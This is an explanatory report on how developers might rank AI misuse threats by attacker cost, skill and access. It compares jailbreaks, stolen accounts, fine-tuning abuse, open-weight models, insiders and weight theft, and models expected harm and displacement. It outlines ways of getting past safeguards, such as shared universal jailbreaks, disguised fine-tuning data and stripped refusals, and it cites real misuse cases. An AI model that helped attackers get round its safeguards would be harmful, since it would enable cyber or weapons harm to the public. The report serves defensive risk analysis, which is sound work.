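# Weighting AI misuse threats by attacker cost, skill and access

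## Ways to misuse a guarded AI model, and what each demands of the attacker

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse roughly as deliberately using an AI model to cause harm against its developer's wishes. Developers worry most about models helping with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. To prevent misuse, a developer can train better classifiers, the models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. It can also check who its users are, harden the servers that hold the model, or watch its own staff. Each measure stops only some attackers and takes money and engineers' time away from the others, so the developer has to decide which attacks to stop first.

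A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a particular task by training it further on additional data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights and fine-tuning this way. Safeguards are measures to stop a model from helping with harm: refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and account bans. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a field, so an attacker can reuse it.

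Attacks on a guarded model range from a cleverly worded prompt to a state operation that copies the weights. Prompt-level attacks use the model's ordinary interface, so very many people can attempt them. In a weight-level attack, the attacker holds the weights and can remove the safeguards. Very few people can steal weights from a well-defended company, but those who do have the whole model and can use it unmonitored. The central question is which kind of attack matters more for catastrophic misuse, the kind that could kill people on a mass scale or do comparable damage.

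### Seven routes

The table lists the attack routes in rough order of how much they demand of the attacker. The skill column covers only skill with AI models, not knowledge of biology or hacking. The need for that knowledge depends more on the intended harm than on the route.

| Route | Cost to the attacker | Skill with AI models | Access | What the attacker ends up with | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
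| Ordinary requests that look harmless | Almost nothing | Little | Public interface | Piecemeal help, until someone notices the pattern | Monitoring, account bans |
| Jailbreak | Minutes to copy one, a week or more of work to find one on a well-guarded model | Little to copy, much to invent | Public interface | Help the model would otherwise refuse, until the developer patches the hole | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring |
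| Bought or stolen account | Low, with some risk of arrest | Little | Someone else's login or key | The same guarded model under a false name, occasionally a less guarded one | Identity checks, watching for leaked keys |
| Misuse of fine-tuning access | Moderate | Substantial | The developer's fine-tuning service | A model with weakened refusals, still on the developer's servers | Screening of training data |
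| Downloaded open-weight model | Hardware or rented computing | Little if someone else has removed the refusals | Public download | A somewhat weaker model that nobody monitors | Filtering of training data and testing, both before release |
| Insider | A career, possibly prison | Varies | Internal systems | Anything from unguarded use to a copy of the weights | Few people with access, two-person approval |
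| Theft of weights | Very high | Enough to run a large model; the hard part is the break-in | Internal systems, by intrusion | The full model, unmonitored | Security of servers and weights |

An attacker can misuse a model through ordinary requests, without exploiting a technical flaw, by splitting a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent or by lying about who is asking and why. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* described people who accessed Anthropic's model Claude from a region where the company does not offer it and obscured the purpose of their biology work. Anthropic did not know whether they wanted a weapon, but cut them off because of the concealment. A vaccine laboratory could have asked the same questions about a virus, so a classifier that reads one question at a time has little evidence of intent.

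Jailbreaks vary widely in cost, in the range of harmful output they unlock, and in how much they degrade a model's answers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found that the cost of breaking leading models differs more than a hundredfold between models. Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehavior while others allow a wide range of harmful output. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic was somewhat reassured by the poor quality of many jailbroken answers. The case for that reassurance is now weaker. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks on five models. Many of them reduced performance, especially on reasoning tasks, but one automated attack got past the classifiers with almost no loss of performance.

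A stolen account usually gives the attacker the same guarded model that everyone else has, but under someone else's name, so the ban and the bill go to the account's owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes data thieves who took a company's AI access key from one of its software suppliers and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks. Some keys would be more useful to a thief because Anthropic lets certain vetted customers use its models without the real-time classifiers, which removes one barrier. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked keys from those organizations.

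Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service. The attacker in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) submits training data that looks harmless, aiming to produce a model that will help with any crime. The developer can screen the data beforehand and, because the model stays on its servers, monitor how the customer uses it. But the attacker needs only one disguise that gets past the screening.

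Downloaded models don't fit the table's order. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) notes that other people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. An attacker who settles for one of these may spend less than one who has to find a new jailbreak. They give up some capability, but not much, since Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Nobody can recall the weights after release. An attacker can also combine open and closed models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes an adversary who has both a weaker model without safeguards and a stronger one with them, and who can use each for the tasks it will do.

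A distinction in NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, helps explain the last two routes. Unauthorized use means abusing legitimate access, as a jailbreaker does, while unauthorized access means breaking in. Insiders blur the line because an employee may already have the right to access the weights, and may act alone or help an outsider. NIST suggests limiting access within the company or requiring two people to act together, and Shah and colleagues likewise want fewer staff to be able to reach the weights on their own. An outside thief has the hardest job, which is to get into a defended network, copy a very large file out unnoticed, and then find machines able to run it. A thief who succeeds gains what RAND, an American research organization, calls the "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the stolen model.

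### Finding an attack and reusing it

An estimate of the effort an attack takes is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the attacker had to find the attack or could copy it. Only the first person has to find it, but everyone who uses it has to apply it to their own task. If a jailbreak takes *F* hours to find and *r* hours to apply to a new task, and *n* people each use it for one task, they spend an average of *F*/*n* + *r* hours each.

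In a public challenge against an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, the four people who got through all eight questions needed about 50 hours on average. Even after seven answers, the eighth took at least three more hours. If *F* is 50 and *r* is 3, a lone attacker spends 53 hours, while each of a hundred attackers who share the jailbreak spends three and a half. This arithmetic underlies Anthropic's 2025 ranking of threats. Anthropic put publicly available universal jailbreaks first, and judged it unlikely that attackers would make their own, exploit the exemptions for trusted users or steal the weights.

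Developers can make published jailbreaks harder to reuse. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. Attackers can still use the underlying method, but someone has to rework it first. Anthropic says that it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. Developers can't patch copies of a model's weights that other people already hold. Once someone has trained the refusals out of an open model and shared the result, everyone else only has to download it. The same would be true of stolen weights if the thief published them, though a state that stole a model for its own advantage would have good reason not to.

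### Skill, and who has it

Inventing a jailbreak, fine-tuning a model or running one on rented machines takes skill with AI models. This differs from skill in the harmful field, such as a virologist's or a professional hacker's, and an attacker may have plenty of one and none of the other. Attackers can make up for a lack of skill with AI models by using a jailbreak someone else has shared, and the model's answers can at least partly make up for a lack of skill in the field. Many misusers turn to a model mainly for that help. Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) for $400 to $1,200 a package and apparently could not have built its core components without Claude.

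It is less clear how far the substitution goes outside software, because the attacker cannot simply run the result to see if it works. The testers in Anthropic's chemical weapons challenge had a grader to tell them whether an answer was good enough, and on one question they needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback. A real attacker has no grader, and one who knows no chemistry may be unable to tell a sound answer from a confidently worded mistake. Attackers also face obstacles other than knowledge. NIST points out that harm to public safety often requires physical infrastructure and a means of distribution, and that a model may help with only some of the tasks involved. A diagram in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows the same idea as a ladder in which every actor starts with some rungs in place, AI adds a few, and the gaps that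 remain still keep the actor from doing harm.

Which rungs are missing depends on the attacker. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), the work of a security company, runs from non-technical people through technical non-experts, crime groups and cybersecurity experts up to nation-states. Irregular built that scale for hacking. For misuse in general, five types will do:

- Unskilled individuals have little money and no expertise, and depend on what others have made: copied jailbreaks, open models with the refusals already gone.
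- Skilled individuals, such as a trained biologist or a good programmer, have no organization behind them but can judge an answer or find an attack for themselves.
- Criminal groups can pay for specialists. They want profit, so stolen accounts suit them well and mass death generally does not.
- Terrorist groups may want mass death, and their technical ability varies widely.
- States have the staff, money and patience for weight theft, and their operatives have less to fear from the police.

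An attacker's type does not determine its route. A group that Anthropic ties to Russian espionage used Claude in operations that targeted more than 20 organizations, without needing to steal any weights. States will use an easy route when it works. A lone hacktivist with stolen keys kept up a campaign against several victims. Anthropic estimates that the same campaign would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking, and found that the user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the other parts of the risk score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). These are only the accounts Anthropic caught, and it may have missed the most skilled users. Still, skill alone looks like a poor way to sort attackers by danger, at least in hacking.

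### Two simple answers that fail

No developer can afford to defend against every threat, and defenses also burden honest users. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic gave its Fable 5 model a wider safety margin than earlier ones, so its classifiers can block requests that may well be harmless. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the drawbacks of very restrictive measures would outweigh their benefits, and declined to promise protection against every unlikely path to misuse. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that position, but NIST, which has no product to sell, also holds that basic restrictions and user checks can manage many chemical and biological risks, and that a developer may not need the strongest protection for its weights unless it expects sophisticated, well-funded attackers. In comments on NIST's guidance, the research group GovAI asked NIST to rank its recommended practices so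 that developers would know where to put their resources.

Some of the money would also be wasted, because attackers blocked from one model can try a weaker one. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, in The Next Web, describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The system also ran on local models, so closing the consultant's account could not by itself shut it down.

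The other simple answer is to defend against the most common attack. Developers can count attempts, but the counts are a poor guide to harm. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 560 had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from machine to machine inside a network after the first break-in. Yet lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk user, based on a score that measures how concerning a case looks rather than how much damage it did. A developer that ranked threats by frequency would have put lateral movement near the bottom of its list. The counts also omit misuse the developer cannot see, and a ranking based on them would put weight theft last until a theft succeeded. Anthropic can examine what people do with Claude, but it has no record of what someone does with a downloaded or stolen model on their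 own machines.

A better ranking has to connect the effort an attack takes with the harm that follows. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes one way to do this, in which testers measure how much work the safeguards force on an attacker, then estimate how much real misuse that work would deter.

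## How cost, skill and access enter an estimate of harm

An estimate of harm can start from the people who want to cause a particular kind of damage in a given year. Only some of them are able and willing to use a given attack route. Some of those would have succeeded without AI, so the route is responsible only for the successes that the AI model adds. Multiplying the added successes by the damage each one does gives the expected harm from the route:

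*H* = *N* × *s* × *g* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of people with intent (an organized group counts as one), and *s* is the share of them able and willing to use the route. The capability gain, *g*, is the added probability that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the harm per success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to commit a kind of sabotage and 20% of them would use a jailbreak. The jailbroken model raises each user's chance of success by two percentage points, and each success does $10 million of damage. The model adds four successes a year and $40 million of expected harm. Expected harm is an average, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths.

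Cost mainly lowers *s*, because every extra hour, dollar or risk of arrest makes some people give up. It can also lower *g*, because an attacker who has a month and spends three weeks getting past safeguards has one week left for the attack. Skill raises *s* for the routes that demand it, but it can raise or lower *g*, since a novice may be unable to use the model's help and an expert may not need it. Skilled attackers can also go after bigger targets, which raises *D*. Access limits *s* for routes through a developer's internal systems, and it raises *g* for anyone who obtains the weights.

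### Why the scores don't add

If each attack has a score from 0 to 10 for ease, gain and harm, multiplying the scores ranks attacks better than adding them. Suppose anyone can copy a jailbreak, but it yields only what a library book already contains. It scores 10 for ease, 0 for gain and 10 for the harm it relates to. Adding gives it 20, which ranks it above an attack that scores 6 on all three and totals 18, even though the jailbreak adds no harm. Multiplying gives 0 and 216, which is the right order. Adding works only if each score is the logarithm of its factor, in which case a gain of zero scores minus infinity.

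The factors also depend on one another. Most of the few organizations able to steal a model's weights are states, which have their own experts and usually have reasons to avoid a mass killing, so they are not typical of the people who want to do harm. Multiplying the average ability of all attackers by their average intent would therefore give the wrong answer. Analysts have to calculate the product for each type of attacker separately and add up the results.

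### Displacement and the cheapest route that suffices

When a developer blocks a route, some attackers reach the same end by another. Displacement, *d*, is the share of blocked attackers who do so, counting only those who would have succeeded because of the model. Blocking a route completely therefore prevents only *H* × (1 − *d*).

An attacker who needs a certain amount of help has no reason to spend more time or money on it than necessary, so the effort required is set by the easiest route that provides enough help. Making other routes harder doesn't affect this attacker, and making the easiest one harder adds effort only until the next easiest becomes the better choice. Suppose a jailbreak takes 10 hours and setting up an open-weight model takes 30. If safeguards raise the jailbreak time to 500 hours, the attacker can switch to the open-weight model and spend only 20 more hours than before,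 provided that model is good enough for the job. If it isn't, the attacker has to spend 490 more.

In the same invented example, suppose 200 of the 1,000 people are willing to spend at least 10 hours, 120 of those at least 30 hours, and five at least 500 hours. The open model adds one percentage point to the chance of success, half as much as the jailbroken one. At first all 200 use the jailbreak. After the developer hardens the model, only the five people willing to spend 500 hours still do, and another 115 use the open model if there is one.

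| | Before hardening | After, no open model | After, with an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using the jailbreak | 200 | 5 | 5 |
| People using the open model | 0 | 0 | 115 |
| Expected harm added by AI | $40 million | $1 million | $12.5 million |
| Harm prevented | – | $39 million | $27.5 million |

A tester who looked only at the jailbreak would estimate that the safeguard prevents $39 million in harm. The true figure is $27.5 million, because about 59% of the blocked attackers switch to an open model. This displacement offsets only about 29% of the $39 million, because the open model helps them less than the guarded one. If the two models were equally good, the safeguard would prevent just $16 million. How closely open models match closed ones can therefore matter as much as the strength of the jailbreak defense.

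The same formula applies to weight theft. Suppose two hostile organizations want to cause a $10 billion disaster, each has a one-in-twenty chance in a given year of being able and willing to steal the weights, and the stolen model would add ten percentage points to the chance of success. The expected harm is $100 million, more than the jailbreak's $40 million. But if there is on average only one such organization every five years, the expected harm falls to $10 million. A guess about how many organizations intend such a disaster can therefore change whether prompt-level or weight-level attacks matter more.

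### From hours of effort to a chance of success

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) details how an attacker's effort translates into harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers novices, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an effort counts as an attempt only if it takes more than two weeks.

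The method needs three curves. Experts estimate the first two, which show how a novice's chance of success grows with the time invested (the time-cost curve) and how long novices keep trying before they quit. Paid testers supply the third, the evasion-cost curve, by trying to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards while the developer records how many they fulfill over time. The testers keep their accounts during the exercise, but the developer adds time to their scores for each ban they would have received.

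The yearly risk is then

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* the damage per success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that novices put in. The integral is just the average chance of success, given that some people persist longer than others. The developer works out *R* for a world without the AI assistant and again for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

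Safeguards enter by stretching the time-cost curve:

*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

A novice makes *Q* requests a day, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days, and getting them past the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days. If a project needs 100 requests at five a day, and evasion takes 40 days in total, the novice has the same chance of success on day 60 as they would have had on day 20 with an unguarded model. The safeguards prevent harm to the extent that novices quit between day 20 and day 60.

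This equation leaves out displacement, in which attackers give up on jailbreaking the assistant and use something else. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards slow novices down without changing what they ask or in what order. Under that assumption, a novice who faces very strong safeguards spends the whole attempt on jailbreaks and is less likely to succeed than a novice with no assistant, so releasing the assistant with strong enough safeguards would seem safer than never releasing it. To correct this, a developer can keep the curve for the safeguarded assistant from falling below the curve for a world without the assistant, and include in that world the open models and other tools that attackers already have. The method allows this correction, since Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false and argue that a developer can make every one of them err on the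 side of caution.

The calculation also holds the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out people who would try only because an assistant makes it easier. It assumes the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, so any skill the assistant provides counts only as hours saved.

The calculation can also estimate how fast a developer must react. Clymer and colleagues used illustrative settings to simulate a universal jailbreak appearing partway through a model's deployment. The risk took three months to cross the danger threshold, because novices need a long time to finish an attempt. A developer who fixed the problem or restricted the model within one month would have acted in time. This result does not apply to harms that an attacker can cause quickly or with a few requests, and the paper leaves those cases open.

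### The expensive steps of an attack

A single curve for the whole attack doesn't show which parts are hard. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is that it sharply cuts the cost of steps that used to be slow, expensive or open only to experts. They split an attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance (studying the target) to the final act, such as stealing data, and call a phase a bottleneck if it accounts for at least 10% of the total cost.

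To find the bottlenecks, researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to assess 13 major attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The experts estimated how many days each phase would take a moderately skilled Google security specialist without AI, and the researchers converted that time into money at $500,000 a year. Weaponization, or building the malicious software, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance accounted for 19%, and installing the software on the victim's machines for 3%.

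Each phase's share of the total cost limits how much AI can save there. If a model cut the cost of weaponization by nine-tenths, the whole attack would cost about a third less. The same cut to installation would save less than 3%. After the cut to weaponization, reconnaissance would account for about 28% of the remaining cost, so the next improvement in AI would matter most there. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as costs shift, and plan to keep updating their analysis. When developers choose what to block, help with an expensive phase deserves more attention than help with a cheap one, even if users request it less often.

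The prices have limits as a measure of attacker cost. The survey fixes the skill level, so it doesn't show who could do the work at all. It also leaves out the risk of arrest and prices labor at a Google salary, which few criminals earn. One unusual case can also distort an average. Where the final phase was a bottleneck, it cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 with SolarWinds excluded.

### From benchmark scores to damage

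*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to filling in the whole formula. The study, led by the nonprofit SaferAI, multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Its nine scenarios range from an amateur with up to $1,000 who diverts a company's invoice payments by phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages), through ransomware crews of about ten people with about $1 million, to state units that sabotage a power grid or steal weapons designs.

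For each scenario, the researchers first used crime statistics, past cases and expert review to estimate the damage without AI. They broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hackers' methods, and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every step. The attack's chance of success is then the product of the chances at each step, so doubling the chance at one weak step doubles the chance that the attack succeeds.

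Murray and colleagues next estimated how AI changes each number, using two benchmarks, Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. They asked experts to suppose that an AI model can solve a given puzzle and all the easier ones, then estimate how many attackers there would be and how likely each step would be to succeed. Nine experts did this for one scenario, ransomware against small firms, in two rounds with a discussion in between. That scenario alone took about 50 estimates per expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

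AI at the level of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. AI did not clearly help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, and no single factor drove the increase across the scenarios. A ranking based only on whether AI lets more people attack would miss part of the damage, because AI also raised the chance of success and the harm per attack. When AI was assumed to solve every task in both benchmarks, the estimated damage rose well above the 2025 level.

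The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large firms, where expected damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the lopsided ones in the no-AI estimates, and this lowered the averages. At least part of the fall therefore comes from how they handled uncertainty, so the fall is weak evidence that AI makes elite hackers less dangerous.

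All nine estimates assume that attackers have full use of the AI model's abilities. Murray and colleagues note that one could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, and say they left this out because determined attackers could still jailbreak the leading models. That was a fair simplification for estimating total damage, but the results cannot be used to rank jailbreaks, stolen accounts and stolen weights against each other, because these routes differ in that probability.

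A Bayesian network can also handle factors that affect one another. It is a diagram in which arrows connect variables, and each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) sketches one for AI-aided phishing. Its variables include the AI's command of language, the type of attacker and the quality of email filtering, and its outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. New evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. The sketch does not calculate a level of risk.

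In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing messages from a fully automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The same study found that another AI model detected 97.25% of phishing messages without a false alarm. If a company's filter did as well against the AI-written messages, only about 1.5% of them would lead to a click. A click rate measured without a filter is therefore a poor guide to harm, as is a jailbreak's success rate when attackers have other routes.

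### How far to trust the numbers

Most of the inputs are opinions. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. One gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently overlooking the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The human experts predicted larger increases in total damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger. The two groups agreed on probabilities to within 6% on average, but disagreed about quantities, such as how many people would attack and how much damage they would do.

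Errors also compound when factors multiply. If each of four factors could be off threefold in either direction, their product could be off 81-fold. Independent errors partly cancel, which narrows the likely range to about ninefold either way, but that is still wide enough to reverse many rankings.

Intent is the hardest input to obtain. Attackers do not publish their plans or failures, and victims often keep quiet. Jackson and colleagues add that security companies, a main source of data, may exaggerate threats that help them sell products. For attacks that have never happened, there is no past count of attackers to scale up. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium processing plant. The starting estimate of such attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. Most catastrophic misuse has never happened, so someone has to guess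 the absolute number of attackers.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but argue that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree. They also note that the aviation and nuclear power industries took decades to develop their methods of measuring risk. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than having none. They also warn that combining many cautious assumptions leads to false alarms and needless burdens on developers. Jackson and colleagues respond to the shortage of data by arguing that labels such as "high" and "medium" also rest on judgment and are too coarse to show small changes.

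These replies make a persuasive case for writing the calculation down, since a developer who has to choose a number for displacement will at least notice that it matters. They do less to justify trusting the totals. Comparisons between routes are more reliable when the same people would use either route for the same purpose, because *N* and *D* then cancel and only *s* and *g* remain. Testers can partly measure both by timing attacks and checking how much the resulting help improves people's work, which makes it feasible to compare a jailbreak with a downloaded model. This method doesn't work for comparing a lone novice's jailbreak with a state's theft of weights, because the attackers, their aims and the scale of the damage all differ, and the estimate of intent doesn't cancel.

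## Why most possible attacks never happen

Intent is easier to estimate when attackers want money, because few criminals keep up an attack that loses it. This helps explain why only a small fraction of internet users become victims each year, even though many neglect basic precautions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that many attacks that look easy would lose money on average, so nobody carries them out on a large scale. Developers could ignore many possible AI misuses for the same reason if every attacker wanted money, but some of the people they worry about most have other aims.

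### The weakest link and the sum of efforts

Most internet users never meet a persistent attacker. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley notes that if two million criminals were preying on two billion users, there would still be a thousand users for each criminal. Security engineers often assume a weakest-link model, in which a system is only as safe as its easiest way in. That model makes sense when one determined attacker faces one target, but it can't describe every user's situation at once.

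An attacker who goes after users in bulk faces a sum-of-effort defense, meaning that the attack is profitable only if the gains from the few users who give way exceed the cost of attacking all of them. Florêncio and Herley's example is guessing passwords from the names of users' dogs. A dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but the attacker doesn't know in advance whose, and learning the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each name takes $1 of effort to find, one name in 10,000 opens an account, and each account yields $1,000. A million names then cost $1 million and bring in $100,000. The 100 users with guessable passwords stay safe because the attack would lose money.

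Herley's condition for a sustainable attack is that the average gain exceeds the average cost:

*E*(*G*) − *C* > 0

The average gain, *E*(*G*), includes all the attempts that fail. The cost, *C*, includes finding victims and turning access into money, which Herley thinks most people underestimate. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "mule" to accept the money and send it on irreversibly. Each mule can make only one or two transfers before the bank notices, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of stolen passwords does. Spam isn't very lucrative either. One network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

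The condition rules out some attacks only because attacks aren't free, though people often speak as if they were. Herley argues that if attacks were free, criminals would attack everyone all the time, and spam would drown out all other traffic.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Some attacks cost little more against a million people than against a thousand. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets, *n*, adds very little to its total cost:

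*C*(2*n*) ≪ 2 × *C*(*n*)

Mass phishing and self-spreading viruses are scalable. In a non-scalable attack, the total cost grows in proportion to the number of targets, because each one takes some work. Herley classes most kinds of attack as non-scalable, including any that require research on the victim. Scalable attacks reach far more people, but they are conspicuous, so they attract defenders and rival criminals. Herley concludes that everyone has to defend against scalable attacks, and that the attacks one can neglect are among the non-scalable ones.

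An attacker who works on victims one at a time has to choose rich ones to make up for reaching so few, as Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, according to the paper, so nearly everyone else is not worth this attacker's time.

A shared jailbreak behaves like a scalable attack. In the earlier example, a hundred people who shared a jailbreak spent three and a half hours each, mostly on applying it to their own tasks. If the developer made the jailbreak take twice as long to find, each person would spend four hours; if it took twice as long to apply, each would spend six and a half. For someone working alone, doubling the search time adds 50 hours, while doubling the application time adds only three. A developer worried about widely shared jailbreaks should therefore concentrate on making them hard to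 reuse. Herley makes a similar argument about scalable attacks in general, that even a small charge per target, such as others have proposed for email, would stop them from scaling.

### When targets become rarer

An attacker who must spend effort on each victim has to guess which victims will be profitable. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) worked out how much harder this guess becomes when profitable victims are scarce.

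Call a user viable if attacking them would bring a profit, and let *q* be the share of viable users in a population of *M*. This share is the target density. An attack on a viable user brings a net gain of *G*, and an attack on anyone else loses its cost, *C*. The attacker can't see who is viable but has clues, such as a person's job or address. If the attacker goes after a share *h* of the viable users and mistakenly goes after a share *m* of the others, the expected profit is

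*P* = *M* × [*q* × *h* × *G* − (1 − *q*) × *m* × *C*]

An attacker who targets everyone has *h* and *m* both equal to 1, and profits only if *q*, the share of users who are viable targets, is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If 1% of users are viable, the gain *G* has to be more than 99 times the cost *C*.

Suppose viable users become a tenth as common. If the attacker chooses targets the same way as before, the first term in the brackets shrinks to a tenth and the second grows slightly, so the profit falls to less than a tenth of what it was. This is true of every way of choosing targets, including the best one.

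The attacker can limit the damage by being pickier. Imagine a list of users from the most promising to the least. Profit is highest if the attacker works down the list and stops where

(increase in *h*) / (increase in *m*) = [(1 − *q*)/*q*] × (*C*/*G*)

Beyond that point, each further batch of users costs more in wasted attacks than it brings in. A lower density makes the right-hand side larger, so the attacker stops earlier in the list and leaves more viable users unattacked.

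In Herley's example, the gain is nine times the cost, and the clues are good enough to rank a viable user above a non-viable one 90% of the time. The table applies his figures to a million users at $1 per attack.

| | 1 user in 10 viable | 1 user in 100 viable |
|---|---|---|
| Viable users attacked | 81.8% | 34% |
| Other users attacked | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Victims | 81,800 | 3,400 |
| Profit | about $572,000 | about $17,700 |

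Viable users are ten times rarer in the second column than in the first, but there are 24 times fewer victims and the profit is 32 times lower. An attacker who targeted every user would break even in the first column and lose about $900,000 in the second.

Better clues about which users are viable would help, but they are hard to find. If one user in 10,000 is viable and an attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the clues must be about 500 times as common among viable users as among the rest. By Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, even though doctors have had decades and millions of cases to learn from. Criminals can learn which clues work only from the victims they have already found.

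Variety among targets also protects them. Herley takes the attacker who reaches 34% of viable users and divides those users into 20 groups that each require a separate attack. The most profitable strategy then reaches about 2% of them, although the number of vulnerable people is unchanged.

The paper's algebra doesn't depend on its explanation of the Nigerian emails in its title, which is its least well-supported part. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. Herley suggests that scammers name a country notorious for scams so that only the most gullible people answer. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he had no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps poor scammers use an old script because they can't afford anything better.

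### Two tests against real attacks

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, tested a related prediction on attack records. Software companies keep finding flaws in their products, and an attacker needs an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw, to make use of one. Criminals were already known to use only a small fraction of the flaws available to them. Allodi and colleagues proposed that mass attackers are "work-averse": writing an exploit takes a lot of effort and maintaining it takes very little, so they stay with an old one until too many owners have patched their machines. In the model, the best time to wait before introducing a new exploit is

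*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln[*K*/*y* − *X* × *δ*/(*λ* + *δ*)]

*K* is the cost of the new exploit and *y* is the income from each machine, so *K*/*y* is the number of machines needed to cover that cost. *X* is the number of extra machines the new exploit would open up, *λ* is the rate at which owners patch, and *δ* is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. It makes sense for the attacker to wait longer if the exploit costs more, and less if it opens up more machines. A second exploit for the same version of the same program opens up no extra machines, so the model predicts that attackers will rarely bother with one.

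To test this, the researchers used up to three years of records from more than a million computers running the security firm Symantec's products. They compiled 2,324,500 observations of successive attacks on similar machines and checked whether the second attack used the same flaw as the first, a flaw in another version of the program, or a different flaw in the same version. In all four categories of software, the second attack most often used the same flaw. Even when two attacks were 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit about 20% of the time.

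The data matched the rest of the predicted order less well. For server software, the two kinds of new attack were about equally common. For Internet Explorer, attackers used a second flaw in the same version more often than the model allows, but one pair of flaws accounted for the whole exception. The exploit for one was almost a copy of the exploit for the other, so the second took almost no work to write. That explanation came after the fact, but it fits the theory well.

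The statistical model explained only about 13% of the variation in how many machines an attack hit, and the records don't identify the attackers. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could also arise because very few people can write exploits and they don't have time to write more, but they doubt this because many sellers compete in the underground markets. Which explanation is right may not matter much for predicting the effect of AI, since an AI model that writes working exploits would reduce both the skill and the work an attacker needs.

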